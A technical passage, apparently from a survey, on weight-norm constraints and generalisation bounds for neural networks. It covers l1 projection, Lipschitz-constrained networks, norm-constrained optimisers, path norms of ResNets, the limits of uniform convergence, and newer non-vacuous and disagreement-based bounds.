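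For v = (3, 1, −0.5) and r = 2, the first threshold is θ₁ = 3 − 2 = 1, and a₁ = 3 is greater than it. The second is θ₂ = (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and a₂ = 1 is not greater than it. The third is θ₃ = 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83, and a₃ = 0.5 is not greater than it either. So θ = θ₁ = 1, and the projection is (2, 0, 0).

The projection must shrink all entries that remain nonzero by the same amount. If one had shrunk more than another, moving a little magnitude from the second to the first would reduce the distance without changing the l1 norm. Finding this amount by sorting the entries takes time of order m ln m. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce this to an expected time proportional to m in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*.

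Projection onto the l2 ball only requires multiplying v by r/‖v‖₂. A third option is to multiply v by r/‖v‖₁, which satisfies the l1 bound but doesn't give the closest point:

| Operation on (3, 1, −0.5), radius 2 | Result | l2 distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| l1 projection | (2, 0, 0) | 1.50 |
| Rescaling to l1 norm 2 | (1.33, 0.44, −0.22) | 1.78 |
| l2 projection | (1.87, 0.62, −0.31) | 1.20 |

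The mixed-norm class limits each unit separately, so we can project a layer one row at a time. In the first layer, projection shortens a row that is too long but keeps its direction, so the unit responds to the same input pattern with a smaller weighted sum. In later layers, projection can remove connections. For example, a row with 500 weights of 0.05 and 500 of 0.01 has l1 norm 30. Projecting it to radius 15 gives a threshold of θ = 0.02, so the large weights fall to 0.03 and the small ones to zero. If all 1,000 weights were 0.03, projection would halve them and remove none. A removed connection can return if a later gradient step makes its weight larger than the next θ.

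### Fine-tuning close to the pretrained weights

Gouk and colleagues apply per-unit l1 bounds to fine-tuning, in which a network trained on a large dataset continues training on a small one. They limit the l1 distance between each unit's weights and their pretrained values, instead of the l1 norm of the weights themselves.

Their theorem for fully connected networks explains this choice. Let Bⱼ limit the l1 row norms of layer j and Dⱼ the l1 distance that its rows may move. The bound on the generalisation gap is proportional to

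(Σⱼ Dⱼ/Bⱼ) · Πⱼ 2Bⱼ · √((ln 2d)/n).

The proof splits each weight matrix into its pretrained value and the change from it. The pretrained weights do not depend on the new sample, so on average they do not correlate with random signs, and only the changes contribute to the bound. Halving all the permitted distances halves the bound. But the bound still includes a factor of 2 per layer from simple peeling, or about 10³⁰ over 101 layers. The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not give a useful guarantee for the networks in the experiments.

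After each step of the Adam optimiser, the method rescales the change in any row that has moved too far. Gouk and colleagues chose rescaling over exact l1 projection because the exact algorithm is sequential and runs poorly on graphics processors. Unlike exact projection, rescaling doesn't set small changes to zero.

They fine-tuned ResNet-101, a large image classifier, on seven datasets, tuned the settings of each method and averaged the test accuracy over five runs:

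| Dataset | No limit | l2 penalty | l1 penalty | l2 projection | l1 rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 51.8% | 60.2% | 58.5% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Butterflies | 70.0% | 76.6% | 69.5% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| Flowers | 76.7% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| Pets | 84.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 90.5% | 89.2% |
| Faces | 75.4% | 83.8% | 79.2% | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| Textures | 66.2% | 69.9% | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
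| Caltech objects | 75.3% | 79.9% | 79.2% | 78.5% | 79.1% |

Here the hard limit raised accuracy. Both constrained methods beat their penalty counterparts on every dataset except Caltech objects, and the l1 constraint beat the l2 constraint on five of the seven datasets. The evidence for constraints over penalties is less clear for l1, because the l1 penalty depends on the largest row distance in each layer, so its gradient acts only on the row that has moved farthest. The hard limit pulls back every row that has moved too far.

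As expected, very small permitted distances led to underfitting, while very large ones reduced accuracy only slightly, perhaps because training stopped early. On a small network for handwritten digits, the theoretical bounds were still too loose to be useful, even with hard limits.

### Monotonic networks at the Large Hadron Collider

Nolte and colleagues use weight limits to guarantee that a network's output never falls when certain inputs rise. They build a network g whose slope in every input coordinate lies between −λ and λ. They then add λxᵢ to g for each such input xᵢ, so the output's slope in xᵢ lies between 0 and 2λ.

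The limit has to apply to each coordinate of the gradient separately. If λ = 1 and the l2 norm of the gradient were limited to 1 instead, the slopes in two monotonic inputs could not both fall below about 0.29, so the network could not be nearly flat in both.

Nolte and colleagues take one way to enforce the limit from *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018). This method bounds the largest entry of the first weight matrix and the l1 norm of each row in later ones, which gives the mixed-norm class with a different first layer. The scheme that trained best for them instead normalises each column of every matrix. Columns usually hold outgoing weights, but Nolte and colleagues write vectors as rows in their layer formula, which would make these incoming weights. This scheme also keeps each slope within λ, but it limits the sum of the slopes' absolute values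 too, which brings back the problem with two flat inputs.

A ReLU network needs a norm product of 2 to compute |x|, so Anil and colleagues instead use GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within small groups of units. A first layer with weights 1 and −1 produces x and −x, sorting puts |x| second, and an output weight of 1 selects it, so the norm product is 1. Networks with GroupSort and these norm limits can approximate any function that satisfies the corresponding slope limit. The peeling proof must change because GroupSort combines several units. For a group of two values a and b, the sorted values are ½(a + b) ± ½|a − b|, and the same steps give a factor of 3B per layer instead of 2B.

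The application is the real-time selection of particle collisions at CERN's LHCb experiment. The selection system reduces 4 terabytes of data per second to 10 gigabytes, and discarded collisions cannot be recovered. Physicists want the score to rise with quantities that indicate a long-lived, heavy particle, so that the system keeps unusual events even if they were not in the training data. The slope limit also stops small detector errors from changing the score much.

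In a simplified test with two inputs, the monotonic network kept a nearly constant share of long-lived particles but lost a few per cent of the particles overall. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) reports that such networks had replaced the decision trees used in earlier data-taking periods by December 2023. Each network has four hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 units. On simulated decays outside the training set, the two-particle version kept more of the long-lived particles than an unconstrained network of the same size and performed similarly on the rest.

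Nolte and colleagues compare their networks with other monotonic models on public datasets. For example, their network predicts reoffending with 69.3% accuracy using 37 parameters, while another model reaches 68.8% using 23,112. These comparisons don't measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy, since the other models are monotonic too. In another test, constrained networks with layers of 1,024 units fitted random labels on three image datasets perfectly, so a norm limit alone doesn't prevent memorisation.

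The accompanying software package, *Monotonic Networks*, also offers an l2 limit on each row. Using the l2 limit for the first layer and the l1 limit for later layers gives exactly the weight bounds of the mixed-norm class.

### Optimisers that never leave the norm ball

Projection repairs a step that has gone too far. Pethick, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs*, use steps that cannot leave the allowed set. Their optimiser, Scion, updates a weight matrix W by

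W ← (1 − γ)W + γM,

where γ is the step size and M is the matrix in the norm ball of radius ρ that points most strongly against the averaged gradient. The new W is a weighted average of two points in the ball, so it also lies in the ball.

For an l1 bound on rows, each row of M would have one non-zero entry, where the gradient is largest in absolute value. Suppose a row is (1, 0.5, −0.5), its gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and the radius is 2. Then the corresponding row of M is (0, 2, 0), and with γ = 0.1 the new row is (0.9, 0.65, −0.45), whose l1 norm is still 2. Pethick and colleagues use other norms, for which each update changes all the weights at once.

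For language models whose first and last layers share weights, one method limits the largest entry in those two layers and a scaled spectral norm of each layer in between. In the last layer, the limit on each entry is ρ divided by the number of inputs, so every row has l1 norm at most ρ. The middle layers have no comparable l1 guarantee. In a square layer of width 2,560 with spectral norm at most 1, a row's l1 norm can be as large as √2,560, or about 51.

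If the size of each step is limited, weight decay also enforces a hard bound on the norm of the weights. When a step adds at most γρ to the norm and weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − γμ, the norm cannot grow past ρ/μ, because at that value the decay removes as much as the largest step can add. Adam's steps have no such limit in spectral norm, so weight decay with Adam doesn't guarantee this bound.

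Pethick and colleagues used Scion to train a language model with 3 billion parameters. The validation loss was 2.890 with the norm constraint and 2.882 without it. Muon, an optimiser that uses similar spectral steps in the hidden layers, reached 2.909, and Adam reached 3.024. The comparison with Adam and Muon is biased towards Scion, because the settings came from a model with 124 million parameters and only Scion's best step size carried over to wider models. The models normalise their activations between layers, which compensates for much of the effect of smaller weights.

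### Transformers with an enforced Lipschitz bound

The drawbacks are much greater when the limit has to cover the whole function. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) removes the activation normalisation from transformers, the architecture of most language models, and modifies attention and the skip connections so that the weight norms imply a Lipschitz bound. It caps the root-mean-square size of each token's embedding at 1 and limits the scaled spectral norm of every other weight matrix after each training step.

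Two of their methods, spectral capping and spectral normalisation, are similar to projecting and rescaling a row, respectively. If a matrix has singular values 3, 1 and 0.5 and the limit is 2, spectral capping changes only the first and gives 2, 1 and 0.5. Spectral normalisation scales the whole matrix and gives 2, 0.67 and 0.33. Capping projects the matrix to the closest one within the limit, measured in Frobenius norm. They approximate this projection with polynomials because computing singular values at every step is slow.

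The norms in these designs differ from those of the mixed-norm class mainly in the middle layers:

| Design | First layer | Middle layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-norm class | l2 norm of each row | l1 norm of each row | l1 norm of each row |
| Anil and colleagues | Largest entry | l1 norm of each row | l1 norm of each row |
| Scion, shared first and last layers | Largest entry | Spectral norm | Largest entry |
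| Newhouse and colleagues | Size of each embedding | Spectral norm | Spectral norm |

On small image classifiers, the limit cost nothing measurable. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of an ordinary one whose bound was 7,619, and it withstood deliberately altered images better. Training on internet text with 145 million parameters gave a different result:

| Limit on scaled spectral norm | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy |
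|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8, with capping | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

A small Lipschitz bound lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. Matching the baseline took four times as much data and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. This bound also greatly overstates how large activations get in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with this bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The weight limits still helped training, since the modified architecture diverged without them.

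## What the bounds say about networks as they are trained

Most networks are trained without any of these limits, so whether the guarantees apply to them depends on how large their weights are after training. We can check this using the margin bound for norms measured after training.

Before training, the norms of a typical network are far too large for the bounds to be useful. Kaiming initialisation, a common scheme, draws each starting weight from a normal distribution with variance 2 divided by the number of weights entering the unit. A unit with 1,000 incoming weights then has an l2 norm of about √2 but an l1 norm of about 35.7. For three hidden layers of 1,000 units, the path norm (the smallest product of layer norms that rescaling can reach) is about √2·35.7³, or 64,000. With 60,000 examples and inputs of length 1, the mixed-norm bound on the complexity is about 800. Training would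 have to reduce the ratio of path norm to margin to about 40 for the margin bound to fall below 1.

### The path norms of ImageNet classifiers

Gonon and colleagues computed their path-norm bound for ResNets, a family of image classifiers with skip connections. They used the pretrained versions distributed with the PyTorch software and 1.27 million training images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The bound on the generalisation gap is the path norm r times the loss's Lipschitz constant (√2 for cross-entropy, the usual training loss) times the factor in the second column:

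| ResNet | Factor | Path norm r | l2 version of the path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 0.088 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 250 |
| 34 layers | 0.11 | Too large for 32-bit numbers | 110 |
| 50 layers | 0.14 | Too large | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
| 101 layers | 0.19 | Too large | 2.9 × 10⁹ |
| 152 layers | 0.23 | Too large | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ |

The training loss of such networks is between 1 and 2, and the gap is of the same order, so the bound would be informative for ResNet18 only if r were about 10 or less. The measured r is about 10²⁹ times that. A sharper treatment of max pooling lowers the factor from 0.088 to 0.060, but this makes no practical difference. For classification accuracy, dividing by a margin did not give an informative bound for any choice of margin.

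If each of the 18 layers contributes the same factor, that factor is about 46 for a path norm of 10³⁰ and 1.14 for a path norm of 10.

Gonon and colleagues suggest looking for bounds based on the l2 version, which is far smaller. But a limit on the l2 version gives no guarantee unless width is also limited, because copying units can shrink the norm. The l1 and l2 values for ResNet18 also imply, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that its weight is spread over at least 10⁵⁵ routes. If a bound included a factor for the number of routes, that factor would cancel the advantage of using the smaller norm.

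Gonon and colleagues pruned a ResNet18 in rounds. In each round, they removed the smallest weights, reset the others to values from earlier in training, and trained the network again. Each round reduced the path norm by a factor of about 3 to 10, and after 19 rounds it was about 10¹⁷. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate on test images than the original, so good accuracy on ImageNet does not require a path norm of 10³⁰. However, even 10¹⁷ is too large for the guarantee to be useful. It is an open question whether training with a path-norm penalty could produce an accurate network with an informative bound.

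Some of the excess comes from the bound itself. Max pooling inflates it, and the bound also allows for inputs that activate every route at once, whereas a real input switches many ReLUs off. Nor does it account for weight sharing in convolutional layers.

### Norms that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some of the best-known bounds do not follow the right trends, which even a bound that is far too large could do. They trained fully connected networks with five weight matrices and 1,024 units per layer on different numbers of MNIST digits, updating the weights after each example. They stopped each run once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, which made runs with different sample sizes comparable.

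The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while the l2 distance between the trained and the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4 and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew about in proportion to n. The spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and the PAC-Bayesian bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro both contain these quantities, and both grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the test error by 63% but made the bounds nearly five times as large. Bounds based on the number of parameters are also vacuous here, but they shrink as 1/√n.

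Nagarajan and Kolter also trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on two independent samples. The distance between the two trained networks grew with n in a similar way, so choosing a better reference point than the starting weights would not have helped. The distance from the starting weights also grew with n when the loss was squared error, so the growth is not due only to cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the weights grow.

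It is less clear how general the growth is. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples. Gonon and colleagues saw no clear trend in the path norm of ResNets as the training set grew, and found that the norm depended more on the number of passes through the data.

### When every uniform bound fails

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the method of bounding the gap for all functions in a class at once. They prove that in some settings this method gives a nearly vacuous bound even when the class contains only the networks that the training algorithm produces on the data in question.

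A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Let each input have one coordinate equal to its label y, which is 1 or −1, and a million noise coordinates, each 0.01414 or −0.01414 at random. The noise part of an input has squared length 200. With 100 examples, one gradient step from zero gives, up to scale, the weight vector w = Σyᵢxᵢ. On a new input, the label coordinate contributes 100 to the margin and the noise typically adds or subtracts about 2, so the classifier is practically never wrong. On a training input, the margin is about 300, because w includes that input's own noise, which adds another 200.

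If we reverse the noise in all 100 training inputs and keep their labels, the label coordinate still contributes 100 but the noise contributes −200, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. Since the noise is symmetric, the reversed sample was just as likely as the original. Therefore, for practically every sample, there is an equally likely sample from which the algorithm could have learned a classifier with a true error of almost 0 but an error of 100% on the first sample. Any bound on the largest difference between true error and sample error in the class must be close to 1.

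Norm bounds are also too loose here. The vector w has l2 norm 173 and the inputs have length 14.2, so the l2 bound for linear predictors gives 2·173·14.2/(300·√100) ≈ 1.6, even though the classifier makes almost no mistakes.

Nagarajan and Kolter prove their result for a linear classifier, a wide ReLU network and an infinitely wide network with exponential activations. Even if the class contains only learned classifiers with a test error of at most ε, uniform convergence cannot guarantee an error below about 1 − ε. The bound fails because of classifiers that do worse on the sample than on new data, which is harmless. But the usual Rademacher argument bounds the gap between sample and test error in both directions together, and PAC-Bayesian bounds, which are normally one-sided, also become nearly vacuous in these settings.

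*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why this does not contradict classical theory, in which uniform convergence is necessary for learning. The classical result is about learning under every possible distribution, while a trained network has to succeed on only one distribution.

Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats this. In the linear example, whether it works depends on which norm is limited. An l2 limit would not help, because w already has nearly the largest margin possible for its l2 norm. Under an l1 limit, however, the largest margin comes from putting all the weight on the label coordinate. That classifier has l1 norm 1 and margin 1, and the l1 bound for linear predictors is about 10.8/√n, which is just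 above 1 for 100 examples and 0.34 for 1,000.

### Explaining a network through a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do much of the work if we apply it to a different predictor. They compare the learned predictor h with a surrogate Q that behaves similarly, and split the expected gap of h into three parts:

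- the true loss of h minus the true loss of Q;
- the generalisation gap of Q;
- the training loss of Q minus the training loss of h.

Only the second part needs a uniform bound, and it needs one only for the class of surrogates.

In the linear example, the surrogate can keep the weight of 100 on the label coordinate and take its noise weights from an independent sample. It has the same expected true error as the original classifier and also classifies the training inputs correctly, with margins of about 100 instead of 300. Since its noise weights do not depend on the training sample, its gap is close to zero, and so are the other two parts. Negrea and colleagues use this kind of partial redrawing for a classification problem modelled on one of Nagarajan and Kolter's.

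Their other application is to small-norm predictors that fit noisy data exactly. In linear regression with more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors reproduce every training label, including the noise. Bartlett and others showed in 2019 that the one with the smallest l2 norm can still approach the best possible expected loss, which equals the noise variance. This happens when the inputs vary strongly in few directions relative to the number of examples, and weakly in very many others. Fitting the noise then changes the weights mainly in the weak directions, where it does little harm to predictions.

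Negrea and colleagues prove that uniform convergence cannot explain this success directly. For any class likely to contain the learned predictor, the largest gap between test and training loss stays above 1.5 times the noise variance. They instead apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, the smallest-norm predictor that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Its training loss on the noisy labels is about the noise variance, and the largest gap among such surrogates shrinks to zero. Adding the small increase in loss from fitting the noise recovers the known result.

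Computing this surrogate requires the noise-free labels, which are unknown. The argument explains why small-norm interpolation works under a given model of the data, but it does not give a computable guarantee for a particular trained predictor.

### Whether norms rank networks correctly

Even when two networks have bounds as large as 10²⁰ and 10³⁰, the one with the smaller bound may generalise better. Gonon and colleagues cite two empirical comparisons from 2020, by Jiang and colleagues and by Dziugaite and colleagues, that tested such rankings. Products of layer norms correlated negatively with the measured generalisation gap, so networks with larger products tended to generalise better, the opposite of what the bounds suggest. The path norm correlated positively with the gap. This is evidence for preferring the path norm, which rescaling cannot inflate.

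The path norm tracked the generalisation gap less well when depth varied. In fully connected networks, Dziugaite and colleagues found that it did not reliably correlate positively with the gap as depth increased. The ResNets have a related problem, because their path norms roughly increase with depth, while larger networks often generalise better in practice.

More recent measurements by Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, show that a spectral bound can be a poor guide to how width affects generalisation. They trained networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST and varied the width of the last seven from 64 to 4,096. The generalisation gap in error rate stayed between 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points, with no clear trend, while Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's bound varied sevenfold. The network with the smallest gap had the second-largest value of the bound,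 although differences of half a point in the gap may be partly chance.

A norm can also rank two classifiers correctly but reveal very little about the difference in their error rates. If we remove the label coordinate in the linear example, the inputs contain only noise. The same algorithm still fits all 100 examples, but it is wrong on half of all new inputs. The l2 bound for this classifier is 2, compared with 1.6 for the original classifier, which is practically never wrong.

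### Measuring distance from the starting weights

Random starting weights contain no information about the data, so it seems unnecessary for a bound to count them towards the complexity. For a linear predictor, only the change from the starting weights affects the complexity, as in the bound for fine-tuning.

*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) shows that this does not extend to whole layers in general. The paper considers functions f(Wx), where f is a fixed Lipschitz function of the entire output vector and W lies within Frobenius distance B of a starting matrix W₀. If W₀ is zero, a finite number of examples is enough to reach accuracy ε at any width, although this number grows exponentially in B²/ε². If W₀ is not zero, no finite number is enough for every width and input dimension, even when B = 1 and the spectral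 norm of W₀ is tiny.

The construction stores the labels in the change from the starting matrix W₀. W₀ identifies each of m inputs by mapping it to its own direction. The change adds the same code vector, which encodes a complete list of m labels, to the output for every input. A ball in m dimensions has room for 2ᵐ well-separated code vectors, one for each possible list. The fixed function f then looks up the input's label in the list. W₀ has a small spectral norm, but its Frobenius norm grows as √m, so a class centred at zero excludes it.

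A variant of this construction with a convex f supports Nagarajan and Kolter's general point. When f is a convex loss with Lipschitz constant L, stochastic gradient descent comes within ε of the best matrix in the class using (BL/ε)² examples, whatever the width. Yet the generalisation gap does not shrink uniformly over the class, so uniform convergence cannot explain why learning succeeds here.

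The negative result relies on a function f that reads the whole layer at once. For ordinary networks with one hidden layer, whose activation acts on each unit separately, Magen and Shamir prove a positive result. Let the output weights have l2 norm at most b, the inputs length at most X, and W₀ spectral norm at most B₀. If the activation is L-Lipschitz with σ(0) = 0 and its slope changes at a rate of at most μ, the number of examples needed for complexity ε is, up to logarithmic factors,

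(1 + bX(LB₀ + (μ + L)B(1 + B₀X)))²/ε².

With b = X = L = μ = 1 and B = 2, this bound is 25/ε² for B₀ = 0 and 225/ε² for B₀ = 2. It does not depend on the width, but it requires a smooth activation, which excludes the ReLU because of its kink. Magen and Shamir do not know whether smoothness is necessary.

### Bounds below 1 for two-layer networks

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, removed the smoothness condition in April 2026. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, they measure

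κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖₂,

where wⱼ⁰ holds the starting weights of unit j. This is the path norm with each unit's incoming weights replaced by their change during training.

The usual proof for the path norm factors each unit's norm out of the ReLU, which does not work when the norm is replaced by the distance from a non-zero starting point. Lei and Xie instead group the units by how far they have moved, with each group covering a twofold range of distances. Within a group, they divide the change in each unit's output by the distance the unit has moved. Handling all units and groups together adds only a factor that depends on the logarithm of the width. They handle units that have barely moved separately, using the norm of the output weights.

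The bound was tested on two binary classification tasks: telling the digits 1 and 7 apart in 13,007 MNIST images, and telling aeroplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks had between 64 and 262,144 hidden units for the digits and up to 131,072 for the other task. Training stopped when the training error fell below 0.1 or when it reached a limit of 20 or 50 passes through the data. With all constants included, the new bound was below 1 in every setting, which was not true of any older bound in the comparison.

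The starting weights account for much of the difference. Under the Kaiming scheme described above, the ordinary path norm of an untrained two-layer network is about 1.6√H, or 817 for the widest one. The ordinary path-norm bound is 4(path norm + 1)/√n plus a confidence term, which gives about 29 before training. At this width, the constants in Lei and Xie's theorem multiply κ by up to 0.28, so the result implies that κ was only a few units.

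The second term in their bound covers functions the network can produce by adjusting only its output weights. Lei and Xie state that this term does not grow with the width under Kaiming initialisation, which is true if the variance of the first-layer weights is 2/H. With the more common variance of 2/d, where d is the number of inputs, the term in the complexity is about √(2H/(dn)). For the digits, it rises from 0.003 at 64 units to 0.20 at 262,144, and it would make the bound vacuous by about 1.7 million units.

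A bound below 1 is also a modest guarantee for these tasks. Guessing between two equally common classes is wrong half the time, so a bound between 0.5 and 1 rules out only predictors worse than chance.

This result is hard to extend to deep networks. Magen and Shamir leave open the case of deeper networks with non-zero starting weights. Existing bounds for deep networks that use the distance from the starting weights still multiply it by the spectral norms of the full weight matrices, which include the starting weights. A square matrix with Kaiming initialisation has a spectral norm of about 2√2, so the product of ten such norms is about 33,000 before training. The distance may not stay small either, since it grew with the sample size in Nagarajan and Kolter's five-layer networks.

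### Bounds that use the learned features

Li and Xu take a different approach to deep networks, based on how many directions a layer's outputs occupy. If 4,096 units have outputs that vary noticeably in only 12 directions across the data, then most changes to the weights reading those outputs hardly affect the network. Simplified, their bound on the gap is

√((1/n) · Σ (width of layer + width of layer below) · (effective rank of the layer below)),

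where the sum runs over the weight matrices and the effective rank counts the directions with variation above a tolerance. They call the sum, in its exact form, the Riemannian dimension. Norms still appear in it, but mostly inside logarithms, so a product of 10¹⁵ contributes a factor of about 35 instead of 10¹⁵.

For the networks with nine hidden layers, Li and Xu report these values:

| Width of the last seven hidden layers | Gap in error rate | Spectral bound | VC dimension | Riemannian dimension |
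|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.1% | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁸ | 6.4 × 10⁷ |
| 512 | 1.9% | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁷ |
| 4,096 | 2.1% | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁷ |

The new measure falls as the network widens, while the VC dimension rises more than twentyfold. But dividing 4.8 × 10⁷ by 60,000 examples and taking the square root gives 28, so the bound is still vacuous unless its unstated constant is very small. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 7.

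To save memory, Li and Xu computed the ResNet ranks from a random sketch that can report a rank of at most one eighth of a layer's dimension. All the ranks they list for ResNet-20 are at this limit, so the true values may be higher. The rank they list for the input images also falls from 384 in ResNet-20 to 0 in ResNet-110, although the images are the same. That drop must come from the tolerance and the scaling by later layers, so it is not evidence that learned features become simpler.

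Li and Xu consider exponential growth with products of norms a basic defect of earlier bounds. But in their own experiments, they use a product of spectral norms in place of the network's local sensitivity, which is hard to compute. Their unconditional theorem depends on the features of the whole population, not just the training sample. They can replace these with measured features only under an additional condition, and it is an open problem when trained networks satisfy that condition.

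### Certificates that do not use the weights

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, obtain much smaller bounds without measuring the network's complexity. They train a second, simpler predictor that has a good guarantee of its own, then count how often the two disagree on inputs that neither used in training. The network's error rate is at most the second predictor's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. These extra inputs don't need labels.

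They applied this to a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and compared it with a norm-based bound by Galanti and colleagues for the same networks. All the bounds hold with probability 99%:

| Upper bound on the error rate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Second predictor trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Second predictor compressed to a few dozen bytes | 3.5% | 35.1% |
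| Second predictor with random weights (PAC-Bayesian) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Measured test error, for comparison | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The method closest to ordinary testing gives the best results. A predictor trained on a random subset of the labelled examples can be tested on the rest, so its guarantee does not depend on the complexity of the network class.

Bazinet and colleagues say the norm-based values are large because cross-entropy training drives up the weight norms. They acknowledge that norm-based bounds have an advantage over theirs in needing no data beyond the training set. Their certificate would be the same for any network that disagreed with the second predictor equally often, whatever its weights, so it does not explain why this particular network generalises.
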